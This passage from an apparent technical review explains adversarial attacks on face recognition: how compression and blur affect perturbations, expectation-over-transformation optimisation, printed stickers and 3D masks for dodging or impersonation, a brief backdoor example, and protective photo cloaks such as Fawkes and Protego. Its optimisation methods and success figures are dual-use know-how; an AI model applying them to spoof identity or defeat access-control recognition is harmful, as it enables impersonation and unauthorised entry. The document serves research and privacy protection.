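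How much this affects recognition depends on the size of the face when JPEG compresses it. In a portrait where the face is 600 pixels wide, an 8-pixel block covers about one and a half pixels of the recognition model's 112-pixel input. Resizing would have removed most of the detail that JPEG discards inside the block anyway. The block's average brightness survives well, because at quality 50 JPEG rounds it to the nearest multiple of 2 levels.

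In the corridor, the man's face is 35 pixels wide, or just over four compression blocks. Each block covers about 36 millimetres of his face, roughly the width of an eye. Quantisation at this scale can remove detail from both the sticker and the face before the image reaches the recognition model.

### Faces compressed below one kilobyte

An uncompressed colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels takes 37,632 bytes. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, published in August 2026 by the face recognition company Innovatrics, examined how to fit such a crop into 1,024 or 512 bytes, small enough for a barcode on a travel document. The crops were already aligned, so the study isolates the effect of compression from changes in face detection.

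The attackers know nothing about the recognition model they want to fool and cannot submit images to it. In one attack, they replace some of a face's fine detail with computed noise, which requires no model. In another, they train a small neural network on photos of 400 other people and tune the perturbation on that network. The third attack uses CLIP, a general-purpose image model, as a substitute for the recognition model.

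All three attacks are designed to reduce a face image's similarity to the original. When each pixel could change by up to 26 levels out of 255, the fine-detail attack lowered the average similarity from 1 to 0.41, the small-network attack to 0.40 and the CLIP attack to 0.64. These averages cover four recognition models, including ArcFace.

The table shows the similarity gap that the fine-detail attack still caused after compression. FAST is the smaller of two neural compressors the researchers trained for faces.

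| Compression method | 8 levels, 512 bytes | 8 levels, 1,024 bytes | 26 levels, 512 bytes | 26 levels, 1,024 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| JPEG 2000 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| JPEG | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| HEIF | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| AVIF | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| JPEG XL | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| FAST | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

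JPEG compression to 1,024 bytes preserved about 57% of the weaker perturbation's effect and 80% of the stronger one's. The other methods in the table also preserved a larger share of the stronger perturbation's effect. Quantisation would produce this pattern, because rounding often removes a small change to a wave's amplitude, while a larger change moves the amplitude to the next step.

Surprisingly, much of this fine-detail attack survived, perhaps partly because the perturbations were made at 112 pixels, so no later resize removed them. The attack also deletes some of the face's own fine detail, which compression cannot restore.

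The remaining gap can shrink either because compression weakens the attack or because it damages the clean face. The measure appears to compare clean and attacked faces after both have gone through the same compressor, since it could not otherwise fall below zero. With JPEG at 1,024 bytes, ArcFace's equal-error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally frequent, was 0.25%. At 512 bytes it was 33.4%, not far from the 50% of random guessing.

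JPEG 2000 has the same problem. It weakened the attack the most, but with images compressed to 1,024 bytes, recognition models missed about 38% of genuine matches on one of the study's datasets, at a threshold that allows one false match in 10,000.

Converting an image from one file format to another can cause similar damage without any attack. Under the 1,024-byte limit, saving a face as JPEG XL and then as HEIF raised one recognition model's equal-error rate to 17.1%, compared with about 0.8% for HEIF alone. A test using attack images that had been converted this way would therefore need unattacked control images converted the same way.

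### Why blur and JPEG ruin some attacks and spare others

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *FIDA* that strong blur and JPEG compression greatly weaken their backdoor attack. The attacker retrains the neural network that turns faces into embeddings, so that a small visible change, such as altered eyebrows, triggers a chosen wrong answer. In tests with a classifier that assigns faces to racial groups, the trigger produced the chosen answer in 99.6% of undamaged images. It worked substantially less often under stronger blur and JPEG compression, although the classifier still handled ordinary faces fairly well.

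*AEGIS* found that degrading images barely weakened its disguise, which changes the colours of the many small blobs that make up a 3D avatar's head. It applied 49 kinds of damage to pictures of 60 disguised avatars and checked whether a recognition model matched each one to the real person. The model matched 0.44% of them on average, and no more than 3.33% (two of the 60 avatars) under any one kind of damage. One test shrank the picture to half size, compressed it at JPEG quality 40 and enlarged it again, as a messaging service might.

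With a weaker version of the disguise, which changed the skin and forehead less, 3.33% of the avatars matched before the images were damaged. The match rate was still 3.33% after blur, shrinking to a quarter of the size and JPEG compression at quality 30. It rose to only 5% with JPEG at quality 10, and to 13.33% with random black and white specks over 5% of the image.

Chen and colleagues found that specks had the opposite effect on the backdoor, making ordinary faces harder to classify but leaving the trigger comparatively intact. The contrast suggests that the attacks depend on different parts of the image. Blur and compression can erase the fine lines of an eyebrow, while scattered specks leave most of its shape visible. A disguise made of modest colour changes across the head can survive blur, but specks add strong errors all over it.

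The size of the perturbation also matters. The image-quality scores in *AEGIS* correspond to a typical change of about 8 levels per pixel for the full disguise and 6 for the weaker one, across all pixels in the face crop. In a separate test with ten moving avatars, the full disguise lowered the average similarity score from 0.61 to 0.04, so it could have lost more than a third of its effect before the average reached the threshold of 0.256.

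*AEGIS* is a dodging attack, so blur can help it succeed. DiffAIM, the method in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection*, attempts impersonation, which does not benefit in this way. It uses an image generator to alter a portrait until recognition models match it to a chosen stranger. Against FaceNet, it succeeded on 79.7% of CelebA-HQ portraits, compared with 1.1% for unaltered ones. It lost little effectiveness after compression and resizing, which is therefore better evidence that the perturbation survived than a low match rate would be. The paper did not test blur.

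DiffAIM's typical change is about 10 levels per pixel, slightly more than the full avatar disguise. The change's frequency content is less clear. The method intervenes only in the last fifth of the generator's steps, when, according to the paper, the generator refines fine detail around the eyes, nose and cheeks. This detail may still be coarse enough to survive a resize to 112 pixels.

The attacks also differ in their access to the target model. DiffAIM and *AEGIS* tune each perturbation on three recognition models and test it on a fourth. A change that works on all three is less likely to depend on fine detail that only one of them uses, so it may also survive blur and compression better. The backdoor attacker has the opposite incentive, because they retrain the target and can teach it to give the wrong answer in response to almost any detail. But perturbations made without access to the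 target can still be fragile. In the compression study, the attackers had no access to the target either, and JPEG 2000 at 1,024 bytes removed about 90% of the effect of their weaker fine-detail attack.

Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of strong blur. The largest Gaussian blur in *AEGIS* averages over a square 7 pixels wide. That is about 6% of the width of a 112-pixel face, but only 1.4% of the width of a 512-pixel face, or about one and a half pixels after the resize. On the man's 35-pixel face from the corridor camera, the same blur would span a fifth of the width.

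## Crafting a perturbation over many conditions

The man in the corridor computed his sticker from four photos taken in one place, but he could have designed it for many angles, distances and kinds of light. In July 2017, two papers on recognising everyday objects gave opposite impressions of whether this could work.

### Stop signs and a turtle

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) perturbed photos of 100 stop signs so that YOLO, a widely used object detector, would miss them. They computed each perturbation from a single photo, cropped to the sign, and allowed much larger pixel changes than usual. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres.

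One of the three attacks takes many small gradient steps, and it made the detector miss every perturbed file. From 0.5 metres, the detector found 29% of the perturbed prints and 65% of the clean ones. From 1.5 metres, it found 27% of the perturbed prints and 28% of the clean ones. Almost none of the attack's effect remained at that distance, although the detector was also missing most of the clean signs.

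Lu and colleagues also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misread the perturbed signs. It labelled one a sports ball, but only in two frames, and they argue that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over frames. Their evidence on angle was thinner because it came from one poster. The detector took a perturbed sign on it for a toilet from one direction at about 20 centimetres, but recognised the sign from the others.

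Distance didn't always weaken the perturbations. When the researchers instead tuned them on a traffic-sign classifier, using 30 other signs, the simplest attack lowered the detection rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres, though 7% is only two signs. They attribute this to the classifier's coarser patterns, which showed up better from further away. They also concede that their attack on the detector needlessly targeted outputs unrelated to stop signs. Above all, none of the three methods included a change of view in the optimisation. The researchers end by asking whether anyone could make an object that stays adversarial under most viewing conditions.

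In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern meant to make an image classifier label it a rifle, and a baseball with one meant to make it pass as an espresso. They took 100 photos of each object while walking around it and moving it up and down. The classifier called the turtle a rifle in 82 photos and a turtle in 2, and it called the baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in 10. It had labelled unperturbed prints of both objects correctly every time. In simulation, the researchers tried 200 combinations of object and target label, and the classifier gave the target label in an average of 83% of random poses.

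These results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues. A classifier only has to name the object in the picture, while a detector also has to find it. The turtle's pattern could cover its whole surface, and Athalye and colleagues had designed it for every rotation but only a narrow range of distances. Their furthest simulated camera was 1.2 times as far away as the nearest, whereas the distances in the stop-sign photos varied by a factor of three. The turtle is therefore stronger evidence that a perturbation can survive changes in angle than that it can survive changes in distance. In December, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reported patterns that fooled two detectors across whole image sequences and as physical objects, though the perturbations had to be large.

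### Averaging over sampled conditions

The turtle's pattern came from expectation over transformation (EOT), which puts the viewing conditions into the optimisation. Let D be the range of conditions the attacker expects, and let t be one condition drawn from it, such as a 10-degree turn in dim light. For a dodging sticker, the computer looks for the δ that minimises

E_{t∼D} [ (1 + cos(f(t(x + δ)), f(a))) / 2 ].

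This is the earlier dodging formula with t inserted, and E is the average over D. The computer can't try every possible condition, so it estimates the average by drawing some conditions at random, simulating how the face and sticker would look in each, and averaging the losses. It then takes one step of gradient descent on that average and draws new conditions for the next step. For their 3D objects, Athalye and colleagues used 40 renderings per step and reused up to 32 of them in the next, because rendering was slow.

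The gradient has to pass back through the simulation to the pattern. This is simple for a change of brightness or a rotation of the picture. It also works for a 3D object in a given pose, because each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of colours on the object's surface, plus a background value.

Averaging over conditions favours coarse patterns. If the attacker in the earlier sine-wave example expects a random sideways shift of up to 3 pixels either way, a wave that repeats every 60 pixels keeps 98% of its effect on the score, on average. One that repeats every 12 pixels keeps 64%, and one that repeats every 6 keeps nothing because the helpful and harmful shifts cancel out. Gradient descent on a single image would have used all three waves, but on the average it gains nothing from using the finest one.

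Attacks on face recognition averaged over several images before EOT. Athalye and colleagues note that a 2016 attack with patterned glasses used a set of portraits, all taken from the front. Simulation can add unlimited conditions to a small set of real photos, but it is less accurate than the photos themselves. Zheng and colleagues combined the two by rotating, rescaling and shifting their four photos of each volunteer to imitate different poses and camera angles.

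### What a compromise costs

Suppose the man's bare face scores 0.62 both at his desk and in the corridor, and the threshold is 0.40. A sticker tuned for either place lowers the score there by 0.30. The two stickers correspond to directions in the space of pixel changes, separated by an angle θ. If the man averages the two losses and keeps the sticker's strength the same, the best direction lies halfway between these two directions. The resulting sticker lowers the score by 0.30 cos(θ/2) in each place.

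If θ is 60 degrees, the compromise lowers both scores by 0.26, to 0.36, which is enough for him to evade recognition in both places. A sticker tuned only for the desk would lower the score further there, to 0.32, but only to 0.47 in the corridor.

If θ is 90 degrees, the compromise lowers both scores by only 0.21, to 0.41, and the system recognises him everywhere. The desk sticker would work at the desk, where the score would be 0.32, but have no effect in the corridor. The compromise therefore succeeds less often than the desk sticker, even though its average score is lower (0.41 against 0.47). This can happen because EOT minimises an average loss, so it may lower the score in every condition without crossing the threshold in any of them.

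With two perpendicular directions, the man needs a perturbation only about 4% stronger to reach the threshold in both places. With four perpendicular directions, the effect in each condition falls to half, and he would have to double the strength to compensate. Athalye and colleagues likewise found that an image needs a smaller perturbation to survive rotations of up to 30 degrees than to survive those rotations plus shifting and rescaling. By their measure of visible colour difference, the changes to the 3D objects' surfaces were about 100 times as large per pixel as those to flat images, although the objects and settings differed too.

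A cloak's strength is limited because the person wants the photo to look normal. A printed sticker can use any colour the printer can produce, so once its colours reach those limits, the attacker can strengthen it only by covering more of the face. When Croft and colleagues optimised the LowKey cloak over several face detectors, the compromise weakened it against the detector it had originally been tuned for.

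### Easy conditions first, or hard ones

Plain EOT gives every sampled condition the same weight. Zheng and colleagues argue that this makes the optimisation harder, because some conditions are far more difficult than others and gradient descent can settle on a poor solution. Their method, PadvFace, uses a curriculum that starts with the easy conditions. It gives each condition the weight

p = 1 − L/λ,

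where L is the current loss under that condition and λ sets how much the difficult conditions count. The formula comes from choosing the p between 0 and 1 that minimises pL + λ(p²/2 − p).

Suppose a dodging sticker scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 under three conditions, so that the losses are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. With λ at 0.8, the weights are 0.25, 0.125 and 0, so the hardest condition has no effect on the next change to the sticker. PadvFace raises λ as the optimisation goes on. At 4, the weights would be 0.85, 0.825 and 0.80, which is almost the same as plain averaging.

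Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods on one volunteer, measuring the average loss over 400 simulated conditions. The curriculum was slower at first but ended with a lower loss. It therefore solved the simulated problem better for that person, but this result doesn't show that the printed sticker worked better.

Judging by the study's physical scores, the curriculum may not have improved on plain averaging. Three volunteers wore stickers made with plain averaging in the trial of the colour map, and stickers made with the curriculum in the main test. The method was otherwise the same, and both tests used a neutral face in normal light. Plain averaging gave dodging scores of 0.22, 0.32 and 0.16, and the curriculum gave 0.27, 0.33 and 0.20, slightly worse for all three people. These differences are too small to favour plain averaging, since the bare-face scores varied by up to 0.04 between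 the two tests. Both versions also left out changes of expression and brightness, so the curriculum had fewer conditions to put in order.

PadvFace beat the earlier hat-sticker method in Zheng and colleagues' main test. The average dodging score fell from 0.38 to 0.31, and the average impersonation score rose from 0.24 to 0.30. But PadvFace's colour correction, which had lowered dodging scores by 0.03 to 0.07, could account for most of the improvement in dodging.

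Yang and colleagues do the reverse in Face3DAdv, which samples difficult conditions more often. The chance of drawing a condition is proportional to e raised to the power of its loss. For impersonation, the loss is the squared distance between the two embeddings. A view that scores 0.5 against the target has a loss of 1.0 and one that scores 0.2 has a loss of 1.6, so Face3DAdv draws the second about 1.8 times as often. Against CosFace, this sampling raised the success rate under changes of pitch from 84.9% to 87.2%. Under changes of yaw or light, it changed the rate by half a percentage point or less.

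Both groups report that their weighting helps, although one gives more weight to easy conditions and the other to hard ones. Both measured benefits are small or uncertain, so the choice of conditions probably matters more than the weights.

### Sampling on a 3D face

Rotating and stretching a flat photo can't reproduce a turn of the head, so Face3DAdv tunes its pattern on a 3D face. A generator network produces the head shape and skin texture, and the software adjusts the generator's input until the rendered face closely matches a photo in its pixels and embedding. The adversarial pattern then becomes part of the texture, so it bends and foreshortens with the face.

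Yang and colleagues compared Face3DAdv with EOT over flat image changes, using patterned glasses tuned on CosFace for impersonation. With random rotations and projective distortions of the flat image, EOT succeeded 99% of the time and Face3DAdv 98%, so the 3D model gave no advantage. When yaw, pitch and light all varied on the simulated heads, EOT succeeded on 60% of images from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard set of photos, and Face3DAdv on 71%. The gap was much wider on the sharper celebrity portraits of CelebA-HQ, where EOT succeeded on 32% and Face3DAdv on 65%.

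The flat distortions may have been milder than the 3D changes, so the kind of change may not explain all of the drop from 99%. Face3DAdv also had an advantage because it was optimized in the same simulator used to test it. Even so, both methods averaged over random conditions and attacked the same model, and the one that sampled turned heads did better on them.

### Patterns that look like faces

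A pattern optimised over many viewing conditions can still depend on the model used to tune it. Xiao, Gao and colleagues saw two signs of this in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, even though they applied random image changes during optimisation. Success against unseen models depended heavily on the starting image, and it rose and then fell as they allowed larger pixel changes. The fall suggests that allowing larger changes caused the pattern to overfit to the model used to tune it.

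To fix this, they adjusted the input to a generator trained on pictures of real faces, instead of adjusting pixels directly. The patch could then show only what the generator can draw, such as eyebrows of a different thickness or eyes of a different colour. Recognition models differ, but all of them have to respond to eyes and eyebrows, so a patch made of such features is more likely to work on a model the attacker has never used.

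Yang and colleagues tested Face3DAdv both with unconstrained pixels and with a generator, so their results help separate the benefit of 3D sampling from the benefit of face-like patterns. The table shows impersonation success rates (%) on LFW faces for glasses tuned on CosFace, with yaw, pitch and light all varied.

| Pattern | Conditions sampled during tuning | CosFace | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
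| Free pixels | None | 31 | 5 | 11 |
| Free pixels | Flat image changes | 60 | 14 | 27 |
| Free pixels | 3D pose and light | 71 | 15 | 28 |
| Face-like | No 3D changes | 48 | 21 | 33 |
| Face-like | 3D pose and light | 72 | 31 | 43 |

When the pattern's pixels were unconstrained, replacing 2D changes with 3D ones raised the success rate by 11 points on the known model but by only 1 on each of the others. Making the 3D-tuned pattern face-like then added 1 point on the known model, 16 on ArcFace and 15 on FaceNet. The first change mainly reduced the loss from domain shift, and the second reduced the gap between models. The two effects were less distinct on the celebrity portraits, where 3D sampling also raised the success rate on ArcFace from 12% to 22%, and the face-like pattern then raised it to 40%.

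Five volunteers also wore printed glasses with both kinds of face-like pattern. The glasses tuned with 3D sampling succeeded 15 to 22 percentage points more often than the others, depending on whether pitch, yaw or light varied.

*Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to the object's shape. Its method, AT3D, designs a printed piece with its own relief that covers part of the face. AT3D uses a morphable model, which describes any face as an average face plus weighted amounts of typical variations. The attack adjusts 224 of these weights, covering identity, expression and skin texture, instead of moving and colouring thousands of surface points separately. A face built this way is smooth, so it probably contains little of the fine detail that a camera would lose.

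With ArcFace as the known model and the piece over the eyes and nose, simulated AT3D attacks succeeded 87% of the time against a commercial recognition service, compared with 75% for 3D pieces with freely adjusted surface points and 36% for flat patterns tuned with EOT. When the piece covered the lower face, however, the flat patterns succeeded more often than AT3D against CosFace (29% versus 22%).

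The researchers then printed pieces for 50 pairs of attacker and target. On three commercial services, the average similarity to the target rose from 8–24 out of 100 to 75–84. One phone or access-control device accepted 23 of the 50 attackers. Three others, tested with ten attackers each, accepted 6, 7 and 3.

AT3D's stated objective uses a single rendering, with the camera position and lighting of the attacker's photo, rather than an average over many poses and lighting conditions. Its physical results therefore show that a pattern optimised without EOT can still work after being printed and captured by a camera, but the study doesn't report success rates separately by angle or lighting. The optimisation also starts from the target's facial shape and texture, so some of the success may come simply from wearing part of the target's face. The main comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because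 it doesn't include an unoptimised copy of the target's eyes and nose.

### Recent patches without sampled conditions

GaP, the forehead patch from Kaznacheev and colleagues, also did well in physical tests, although it was made without EOT. The search used two photos of the same person and added up the similarity scores for all four pairings of a patched photo with a clean one. The patch stayed in the same place on the aligned crop, and the search did not simulate changes in pose or lighting, or printing errors.

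In the video test, with the LFW photos as the database, ArcFace misidentified about the same share of frames in daylight (65.5%) as indoors (63.4%). FaceNet, which the search had not used, misidentified 96% in daylight and 92% indoors. With CelebA as the database, the rates were 72% in daylight and 67% indoors for ArcFace, and about 99% in both settings for FaceNet. The study gives no rates for the same people without the patch, so we can't tell how many of these errors the patch caused. Its list of limitations also describes the physical tests as indoor only, without explaining why.

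The patch may owe its stability to its design. Kaznacheev and colleagues built it from soft grey blobs and made the left half mirror the right. Tinted light disrupts a grey pattern less, and resizing preserves soft blobs. These constraints also helped in digital tests, which involved no camera. Allowing colour lowered success against ArcFace from 81% to 70%, and dropping the symmetry lowered it to 65%. A random search seems to find a good pattern more easily when it has fewer patterns to search.

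Leonenkova and colleagues also averaged when making their phone-screen patches, but over three recognition models instead of viewing conditions. In 125 trials per method, three earlier attacks shown on the same phone stopped the commercial camera from identifying the volunteer 24% to 28% of the time. The new patches did so 48% of the time, and 56% when the optimisation also penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The researchers had expected smoothness to matter less on a screen than in print. A black, white or random screen did not prevent recognition, so the pattern itself mattered.

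### Outside the sampled range

Athalye and colleagues state that EOT gives no guarantee for conditions outside the chosen distribution. If the man samples camera angles of up to 15 degrees above his face, the actual angle exceeds that range about 4.5 metres before he reaches the camera. His sticker may still work closer in, but the optimisation did not cover those angles.

An attacker can widen the range of conditions to be safe, but this weakens the effect in each one. The attacker faces the same choice when the simulation is inaccurate. Zheng and colleagues' colour map is more precise than random variation, but it assumes one printer, one camera and one kind of light. Athalye and colleagues found that colours varied from one 3D print to the next, so they multiplied each colour channel by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3. They expect that a better printer or a more detailed model of its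 errors would have allowed a smaller perturbation.

Random variation can't make up for an effect that the simulation leaves out. If the renderer doesn't simulate glare, gradient descent may put the most important part of the pattern where a ceiling light reflects off the paper, however many renderings it averages. Such omissions may explain some of the drop in Face3DAdv's success between simulated and real faces.

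Even within the sampled range of conditions, a method with a high average success rate can fail on some objects. Success rates for the 200 simulated objects averaged 83%, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and a few objects failed in most poses. The turtle and the baseball were made with the same method and the same range of conditions, but the classifier gave the baseball its target label in 23 fewer photos out of 100.

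## Protective photo cloaks and photos taken later

A man who will pass a ceiling camera in a corridor could leave his face bare and instead cloak the portraits he posts online, in case a search company collects them and compares them with the camera's frame. He can't choose the angle, light or resolution of that later frame, or the recognition model that makes the comparison.

### How a later photo affects the score

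A cloak is part of the stored photo file, so the pose and lighting in a later photo can't distort it and change only the later photo's embedding. A sticker worn by the subject, however, has to work in the later photo itself, where a turn of the head can make it look narrower.

Let g be the similarity score between the new photo and the original portrait, and c the score between the cloaked portrait and the original. If the cloak moves the portrait's embedding in a direction unrelated to the difference between the two photos, the new photo scores roughly

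g × c

against the cloaked portrait. Croft and colleagues' scores for LowKey fit this well, since 0.47 × −0.58 is −0.27 and the measured average was −0.25.

By this approximation, a steep angle or bad light in the new photo doesn't help the system. Suppose the threshold is 0.40 and a weak cloak lowers c only to 0.6. A new photo much like the original (g = 0.8) scores 0.48 and matches the cloaked portrait. A corridor frame (g = 0.5) scores 0.30 and doesn't match, although it would have matched the uncloaked portrait. The greater threat to the cloak is anything that brings c back towards 1, such as a different crop, heavy compression or an unfamiliar recognition model.

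The system also needs only one match. If each of 50 cloaks had a 95% chance of working, independently of the others, all 50 would work only 8% of the time.

### A separate cloak for each photo

*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) described the tool that popularised cloaking. Fawkes first picks another person whose embeddings are far from the user's. For each of the user's photos x, it takes a photo x′ of that person and searches for the perturbation δ that brings the embedding f(x + δ) as close as possible to f(x′), within a limit on visible distortion. Each photo therefore gets a cloak suited to its own pose and lighting. The search doesn't simulate later photos.

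In most of the study's tests, the company that collects the photos trains a classifier on them, and the classifier labels every new photo as one of the people in its training data. Training on cloaked photos makes the classifier link the user's name with the wrong embeddings, so the embedding of a new photo usually falls closer to somebody else's. Cloaking works well only if the system includes enough other people. The classifier misidentified 68% of the user's new photos when it had two people to choose from, and over 99% when it had more than six.

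Shan and colleagues also collected 82 photos of one of the researchers in a wide range of poses, lighting and expressions. They uploaded 50 to three commercial services and used the other 32, uncloaked, as later photos. Without cloaks, the services recognised the researcher every time. Ordinary cloaks prevented recognition in 100% of the test photos with Microsoft's service, 34% with Amazon's and none with Face++. The test photos were the same for all three services, so their pose and lighting can't explain the differences between services.

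The researchers then computed the cloaks on a model they had trained to resist small perturbations. These stronger cloaks worked on all 32 photos with all three services, despite the photos' differences in pose and lighting. This is encouraging for later photos, but the evidence comes from one person, and a perfect score doesn't show how close any photo came to a match.

Changes to the cloaked files also did little to weaken protection. Rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts and zooms left protection at 100%. Blur left it above 98% and lowered the classifier's accuracy on other people by up to 18%. JPEG compression weakened the cloaks but harmed ordinary recognition more.

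Uncloaked photos were a bigger problem. Once they made up more than 15% of the user's stored photos, protection fell below 39%. To counter this, Shan and colleagues propose a second account under another name, with pictures of someone else altered to resemble the user's real face in embedding space. New photos of the user then tend to match the second account. This kept protection above 87% when fewer than 31% of the stored photos were uncloaked, if the user knew which model the company had.

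Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, also compute a cloak for each photo. They tune it on several recognition models and on a blurred copy of the photo to prepare it for unknown models and some loss of detail. This tuning doesn't cover the new crops that weakened the cloak in Croft and colleagues' test. They warn that LowKey doesn't protect people every time and that a specially built system may get around it.

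### One mask for all of a person's photos

Computing a new cloak can take minutes per photo even on a graphics processor, according to Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Protego*. The alternative is to compute one mask per person and add it to every photo. In its simplest form, the computer looks for the δ that minimises the average of

cos(f(xᵢ + δ), f(xᵢ))

over a set of the person's photos x₁ to xₙ. This works like expectation over transformation, with real photos in place of simulated conditions. The mask can prepare only for the variety of poses and lighting in that set.

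*OPOM* (Zhong and Deng, 2022), short for "one person one mask", pushes each training photo's embedding away from a region that represents all the person's embeddings. One version represents them by their average, and another by their convex hull, which contains every weighted average of them. The hull also covers embeddings between those of the known photos, so it may represent views that the person never supplied. The benefit of using the hull appears small. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) quotes mean protection rates of 73.1% for the average version and 74.2% for the hull version, over six recognition models with the mask tuned on ArcFace.

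*Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition* (Chow, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents Chameleon, which likewise optimises one mask over several photos. It tunes the mask on a diverse set of recognition models so that it might also work against models not used in the tuning. A service that has the user's permission and an identical copy of the mask can remove it. But because the photos share one mask, anyone who obtained one photo both with and without it could estimate the mask by subtraction and remove it from the others. Fawkes avoids this by giving each photo a different cloak.

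OPOM and Chameleon also add the pattern at fixed positions in the picture. On a turned face, the part of the pattern meant for the eye may land on the temple. Wang and colleagues say both methods are designed for frontal faces, and that the pattern can look like a phantom face when the head moves in a video.

### Protego's texture on the face

Protego defines its mask on the surface of the face instead of the picture. The mask is a flat texture in which each position stands for a part of the face, such as the tip of the nose. For each photo, a neural network called SMIRK estimates which position in the texture each pixel matches. The software then copies the texture's values to the matching pixels, which fits the pattern to the face's pose and expression, and applies the result to the photo. This takes 93 milliseconds on a fast graphics card.

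The software computes the texture by warping it onto four of the user's photos at a time and measuring their embeddings. The gradient passes back through the warping step to the texture. The texture can change each pixel by up to about 16 levels out of 255.

This adapts the cloak to the pose in the photo the user wants to protect. It does not change the later photo, which normally has no texture on it. If the corridor camera captures the man from above, Protego has not adapted the cloak to that view specifically, and his protection depends on how far the cloak moved the stored portraits' embeddings.

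Wang and colleagues tested Protego on 20 celebrities from FaceScrub, a set of photos from the web, with tens of thousands of pictures of other people in the gallery. For each celebrity, 60% of the photos were used to tune the texture and were also in the gallery, 20% were only in the gallery, and 20% were queries. They measured recall, which is the share of the K closest photos returned by the search that show the person, where K is the number of photos of that person in the gallery.

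Recall was 71.68% without protection and at most 1.05% when Protego protected only the gallery photos or only the queries. The result with protected queries is better evidence that the texture works on new photos, because the tuning used three quarters of each celebrity's gallery photos but none of the queries.

Recall was 18.09% with both sides protected, which can happen when someone downloads a protected portrait and uses it to search for more. The results were similar on LFW, where recall fell from 70.09% to at most 2.22% with one side protected and to 20.00% with both.

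Even a low recall can expose someone, because a stalker may need only one correct result. The actor Bradley Cooper had 92 photos in the gallery, so at a recall of 18%, a search would find about 17 of them. At 1.05%, it would find about one on average, though some queries might find several and others none.

### Why protected photos can match each other

A mask can move all of a person's photos away from the originals and still leave them close to one another. Take two photos whose embeddings have length 1 and a similarity score of 0.5. Suppose the mask adds the same vector to both, with length 2 and at right angles to each. Each protected photo now scores

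0.5 / √5 ≈ 0.22

against the other photo's original. The two protected photos score

(0.5 + 4) / 5 = 0.9

against each other. The mask has hidden the original identity and given the person a new one that is easier to recognise.

Protego counters this by rewarding different embeddings for different protected photos. Part of its loss is −log det G, where G is the matrix of dot products between the protected embeddings in a batch. For two embeddings of length 1 with a score of s, the determinant is 1 − s². This term is therefore zero when they are perpendicular and grows without limit as they become identical. A second term lowers the score between each protected photo and its original.

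When Wang and colleagues removed the first term, recall with both sides protected rose from 18.09% to 78.52%, higher than with no protection. The rest of the method stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the shared shift causes the problem.

### Whether the Protego tests isolate pose

The test photos vary in pose, but the researchers don't report recall by angle. The closest test of pose compares results with and without the 3D design, again with both sides protected. The design lowered recall from 20.51% to 18.09%. The researchers say it helped particularly with extreme poses and expressions, but we can't tell how much from the average. Recall could have fallen by about 24 points on a tenth of the queries and not at all on the rest, or by only about 2.4 points at every pose.

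The tests of file changes also concern the stored photo. Blurring, compressing and resizing the protected faces left Protego's recall largely unchanged. Under the same changes, recall ranged from 49% to 63% for Chameleon and from 33% to 45% for OPOM.

Protego never used the searcher's recognition model for tuning, but three of the nine models it did use had the same architecture and training photos as that model and differed mainly in their training loss. In a harder test, the researchers tuned the texture on three models and tried it on MagFace and FaceNet, which were outside the original group. With both sides protected, recall fell from 98% to 34% on MagFace and from 82% to 20% on FaceNet. For a person with 92 stored photos, 34% recall still means about 31 correct results.

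### FaceCloak starts from one photo

Yahn and colleagues' FaceCloak needs only one photo of the user, while OPOM, Chameleon and Protego need several. An image generator uses that photo's ArcFace embedding to make eight synthetic pictures of the same person with varied poses, lighting, expressions and clothing. FaceCloak then tunes one mask on all eight pictures, pulling their embeddings towards that of a very different person. The user can add the mask to any photo.

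The table gives protection rates in per cent, averaged over six recognition models. Top-1 protection means the closest gallery photo shows someone else, and top-5 protection means the five closest all show other people.

| Model used for tuning | Ordinary people, top-1 | Ordinary people, top-5 | Celebrities, top-1 | Celebrities, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 85.4 | 79.3 | 80.9 | 75.3 |
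| CosFace | 86.7 | 80.6 | 80.9 | 75.4 |
| Softmax | 88.3 | 83.2 | 81.1 | 75.8 |

These rates are not comparable with Protego's recall, because here the mask fails whenever the top search result shows the user, however many of the user's other photos the search misses. The test also used the masked photo as the probe and unmasked photos as the gallery, which is the reverse of what happens when someone posts masked photos. Ordinary recognition errors probably explain little of the protection, because a much weaker mask in the same comparison protected at most about 5% of photos.

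FaceCloak beat the earlier one-mask methods in nearly every test, but while all the methods could change most pixels by up to 8 levels, FaceCloak could change them by up to 32 around the eyes, nose and mouth and in areas of fine detail. Without these higher limits and an added weighting of important pixels, its top-1 rate for ordinary people was 76.6%, below the roughly 79% of AdvCloak, the best earlier method. Allowing larger changes around the facial features raised it to 85.8%. The paper's figures for celebrities conflict, with 81% in the main comparison and 87.5% in the breakdown by component.

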